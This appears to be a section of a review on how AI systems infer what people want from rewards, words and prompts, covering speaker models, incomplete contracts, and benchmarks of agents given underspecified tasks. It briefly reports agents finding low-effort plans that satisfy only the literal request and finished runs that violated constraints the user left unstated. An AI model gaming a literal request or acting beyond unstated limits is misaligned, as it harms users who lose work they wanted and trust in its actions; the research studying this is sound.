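They then had a language model use the same descriptions of the diabetes task to answer the comparisons instead of writing the whole reward. The scores rose to 0.85 with the realistic description and 0.84 with the detailed one. The descriptions contained enough information about the goals, but the directly written code failed to capture it. However, writing the reward directly did better in one of the traffic tests with a realistic description.

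## Objectives stated in ordinary language

People more often tell a robot what they want in words than by setting reward weights. Like a written reward, these words can serve as evidence of what the speaker wants, because the speaker chose them and could have said something else. Jeon and colleagues include sentences among the kinds of feedback their general choice formula describes.

### Why this sentence and not another

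The rational speech acts model is the formal version of the comparison that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw between designers and speakers. With a literal listener as the starting point, it has two steps:

1. A speaker who has w in mind picks an utterance u with a probability that rises exponentially with its usefulness to the literal listener: P(u | w) ∝ exp(β × usefulness of u).
2. The actual listener reasons back from the utterance with Bayes' rule: P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) × P(w).

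*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes a speaker who has to point out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square with one word. If the speaker says "blue", the literal listener is equally likely to pick either blue object. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. If usefulness is the logarithm of the literal listener's chance of picking the right object, and β is 1, the actual listener gives the blue square a probability of 60 percent.

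The usefulness of a sentence to a robot is the reward from the behaviour that the sentence leads to. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still obeys this instruction, but a person who wanted the robot to do nothing would probably have said so.

The table shows one way to fill in the example. The robot can stand still, walk round a pond to its target, or wade through the pond.

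| What the owner may want | Stand still | Walk round | Wade through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No movement | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| A delivery that stays dry | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| A delivery by any route | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The owner can say "Do not go into the water", "Stay where you are" or "Go to the target", and a literal robot would pick at random among the behaviours that fit the sentence. With β = 1, an owner who wants a dry delivery chooses the sentence about water 79 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for an owner with either of the other wishes. If the three wishes were equally likely beforehand, a robot that hears this sentence gives a dry delivery a probability of 77 percent. Walking round the pond is then worth 3.1 points on average and standing still is worth nothing, so the robot walks round.

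The result depends on what else the owner could have said. If "Stay where you are" were not an option, an owner who wants no movement would use the sentence about water 88 percent of the time, as often as one who wants a dry delivery. The two wishes would then be equally likely, at 47 percent each. The robot also needs information about which behaviours fit each sentence. Jeon and colleagues consider getting this information a key difficulty in learning from language.

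### Instructions, descriptions and the speaker's horizon

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, treat a speaker as a reward designer. Their example is a guide who helps someone gather mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its colour and texture. Green is worth +2, blue −2, spots +1 and stripes −1, while red and solid are worth 0. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds of mushroom.

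The guide can give an instruction, such as "Take the spotted red mushroom", or a description, such as "Blue is −2". A literal listener follows an instruction if that mushroom is in the patch and otherwise picks at random. A description changes what the listener believes about one feature and applies in every patch.

The best choice depends on the guide's horizon, H, which is the number of patches the listener will visit, including the one in view:

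usefulness = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in other patches

Suppose the patch in view has a spotted red, a solid blue and a striped blue mushroom.

| Message | This patch | Other patches | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red mushroom" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| "Green is +2" | −1.33 | 1.28 | −1.33 | −0.03 | 1.02 |

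In Sumers and colleagues' mushroom example, an instruction is best if the listener will visit only one patch. If the listener will visit ten, the best message is about green mushrooms, even though none are in view. Similarly, a speaker can mention lava when the map has none, whereas a designer who tests a numerical reward on that map learns nothing about the weight it gives to lava. Sumers and colleagues see this ability to refer to absent things as a main advantage of language over numerical rewards.

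The listener has to guess the speaker's horizon. In simulations, a listener who assumed a longer horizon than the speaker had in mind read too much into the message and did worse than a literal listener. The listener can address this by inferring the horizon together with the reward, summing the likelihood over possible horizons. It then takes an instruction as evidence that the speaker was thinking mainly of the patch in view, and a description as evidence of a longer horizon.

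*How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), by the same team, tested the model with people. The team recruited 119 participants online and kept the 99 who passed its checks. Each sent one message to each of 28 tourists, for 2,772 messages in total. The tourists would visit zero, one or three further patches alone. Participants knew the value of every feature and chose their messages from menus. As the model predicted, they preferred instructions for a single patch and descriptions for longer trips.

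The team then compared ways of interpreting these messages. The first column of numbers shows the average reward per future patch, where perfect choices would earn 1.75. The second shows total regret when the listener also learned from experience over 25 choices.

| Listener | Future reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
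| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

On the first measure, inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it, probably because people did not follow the theory exactly even when the experimenters set the horizon.

Compared with the literal listener, reasoning about the speaker raised future reward by 0.42 for instructions but lowered it by 0.07 for descriptions. In the model, speakers exaggerate when this improves the listener's choices, for example by saying spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1, but participants nearly always told the truth. A robot that judges a description only by the behaviour it leads to, as inverse reward design judges a written reward, therefore ignores the useful fact that people usually mean the number they say.

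### Are people trying to teach?

A robot can also go wrong by assuming that people are trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal person, who does what scores well, from a pedagogic person, who chooses actions that show the robot what scores well.

In one example, a person walks to a goal over either grass or pavement, and a robot has to infer whether grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person picks either path at random, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that starts out undecided and sees the person take the pavement gives a ban on grass a probability of 67 percent if it assumes the person is literal, but becomes certain of the ban if it assumes the person is pedagogic. If grass was allowed and a literal person happened to choose the pavement, the robot that assumed a pedagogic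 person will avoid grass for no reason.

Milli and Dragan prove that, when a person and a robot share the same payoff, taking a teacher literally is at least as good as mistaking a literal person for a teacher. The proof starts with a literal person and a robot that correctly assumes the person is literal. If the person begins to teach this robot, the outcome cannot get worse, because the teaching is meant to help it. If instead the person stays literal and the robot begins to assume teaching, the outcome cannot get better, because the robot was already responding as well as possible.

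They checked this on data from 60 people who moved through a grid with tiles of three colours, each either safe or carrying a 2-point penalty. Some people earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them. As the theorem predicts, the robot that assumed people were teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the robot that assumed people were literal did with teachers.

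Assuming that people were teaching did not help the robot, even when they were trying to teach. One reason is that the teaching model fit only 70 percent of these people better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. This explains only part of the gap, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

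A robot needs to get the right reward from a designer model, and a model that fits people's past behaviour better does not guarantee that. Milli and Dragan construct a small example in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as another does, but gives the true causes of that behaviour a lower probability (12.5 percent against 14.8 percent).

This seems to conflict with the mushroom study, where reasoning about the speaker helped, but the two papers use "literal" differently. Milli and Dragan's literal robot still infers a reward from what the person did, whereas Sumers and colleagues' literal listener only carries out the words. The listener that assumes a horizon of 1 is closest to Milli and Dragan's cautious robot, and it beat the literal listener. But caution lowers performance when people are giving general advice, and this listener did worse than the one that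 assumed a horizon of 4 because two of the three itineraries included further patches.

### Contracts and their unstated terms

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a written reward with a contract. A complete contract would specify a worker's payment for every action in every situation, but in practice nobody can write one. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

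Economists give several reasons for gaps in contracts. People do not think of everything, and thinking further takes time and money. A court may be unable to verify some conditions. Sometimes both sides leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate, or to let a court decide, when more is known. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in reward design for nearly all of these reasons, and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

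Contracts work even though they are incomplete, because other institutions fill the gaps. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks round the vase. If the worker broke it, a court might make them pay for it, the employer might fire them, and they would probably feel ashamed. The contract therefore has implied terms as well as written ones, and a robot whose reward included only the written terms would knock the vase over.

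The comparison fails here because courts, dismissal and shame do not constrain a robot, so its designers would have to build a substitute. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that the robot predict whether the community would judge an action wrong, and subtract points if so. A court can also fill a gap in a contract after the event, when the facts are known, but the robot has to decide before it reaches the vase.

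Another apparent difference is that workers have interests of their own, while a robot in principle has only its designer's goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this difference matters less than it seems, because a robot given the wrong reward has goals that conflict in practice with its designer's.

A fixed list of norms would not be enough. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients. The robot needs to learn how a community judges actions in context, which differs from learning one person's preferences. In inverse reward design, the community's norms would belong in the prior.

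The economics of contracts also suggests caution in rewarding things that are easy to measure. Schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay by test scores, because score-based pay draws effort away from goals such as creative problem-solving. Similarly, a designer who cannot reliably reward a self-driving car for cooperating with other drivers may need to reward speed less than would seem best if speed were the only consideration.

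*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models. Nobody can write a complete contract for a language model, because it would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and response.

### What agents do with an incomplete prompt

A prompt to a language-model agent leaves out much of what the user wants. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes the gap between the prompt and what the user wants as the same gap that separates a proxy from a true reward. An agent may find a low-effort plan that satisfies the literal request but is not one the user would have accepted.

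How much a prompt leaves open depends on the context as well as the wording. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when it and the available context together do not determine which actions the user wants. "Delete the old report" would be underspecified in a folder with five reports, but not in a folder with only one.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) uses 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone to test whether agents find requirements that the user never states. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that each person can listen to a podcast with one earbud. Connecting the AirPods satisfies the literal request. But the phone is playing in stereo with the balance turned far to the right, so the agent also has to switch to mono and centre the balance. It can discover both problems by checking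 the settings.

The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the scenarios and, on average, satisfied 72.7 percent of a scenario's requirements. Newer models were not always better: GPT-5 passed 44.9 percent of the scenarios, but its successor GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5 percent. When agents met only some of the requirements, a common reason was that they acted without first exploring their environment.

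These rates are weak evidence of how agents handle ordinary requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and the agents could not ask questions. Developers have also released much stronger models since.

Agents can do well when the unstated need is easier to guess. *AURA* (2026) used 100 questions whose wording hides what the user needs to know, and had a language model score from 0 to 1 how well each answer covered that need. Literal answers scored 0.223 and an ordinary agent scored 0.733. An agent with a separate step for inferring the user's intent scored 0.804, so most of the improvement over literal answers came without that step.

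### Missing goals and missing limits

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when different parts of a request are unclear. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and in each of the others the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary (ambiguous goal), or named the file without saying what to do with it (missing goal). They ran five models in each of four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools, for 20,160 runs in total.

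Agents that asked a question received no answer. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run that included a question and replaced its result with the same system's average result on the complete version. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Version | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
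| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When the goal was missing, agents usually failed to finish, and answers to their questions would have nearly tripled their success rate. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as with complete instructions, but every finished run violated a constraint. They also rarely asked questions. An agent can keep working without knowing its constraints, but it soon finds that it cannot continue without a goal.

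The zero in the last row comes from scoring that counts rules the user left out of the request, and an agent may have had no way to guess some of them. The result shows how much damage an omission can do, but not how many of these mistakes a sensible person would have avoided.

Success with complete instructions did not predict success with incomplete ones. The two GPT models did best on the complete versions and worst on average across the other six versions. How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness. With the NullClaw harness, they asked in 26.6 percent of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent with the other three harnesses.

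*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found agents similarly ready to go ahead in 69 groups of server-management tasks based on real incidents. The tests varied how clearly the request stated its purpose and target, and how far any damage could spread. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear. Signs that a mistake could do widespread damage only weakly affected what they did, though a cautious planner would hold back most in those cases.

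Reasoning about the speaker can make the problem of missing limits worse. In Sumers and colleagues' model, a listener who hears "Green is +2" also concludes that no texture is likely to be worth as much as +2 or −2, because the guide would have mentioned it. By the same logic, an agent could take a user's silence about private files as a sign that the user does not mind who reads them. That would be reasonable if the user had thought about private files. Otherwise, the silence is no more informative than a lava weight of zero in a reward written for a map without lava.

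*Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that incomplete prompts lower performance considerably, and that little can be done about this without information that only the user has. Its method produces guidelines on which details users should state for each type of task. Following them improved performance by 15 to 82 percent on average. Models can also use the guidelines to decide what to ask the user. This raised the share of incomplete programming problems solved at the first attempt by 33 percentage points, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 14 points.

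### Model specifications

Developers also write documents, called model specifications, that state in ordinary language how a model should behave in general. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to provide one.

A specification can fill gaps in a prompt, somewhat as implied terms fill gaps in a contract. If the specification tells the model to check for backups before deleting anything, a user who asks for more disk space does not have to mention backups. The user's silence about backups is also easier to interpret, because the user had no need to repeat a rule that already applied.

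A specification is also a written objective, and people write it with certain situations in mind. The people who wrote a rule about deleting files may have been imagining a personal laptop, while the model now manages a hospital's servers. The model has to interpret the rule in view of the situations its writers had in mind, as a robot would interpret a proxy reward.
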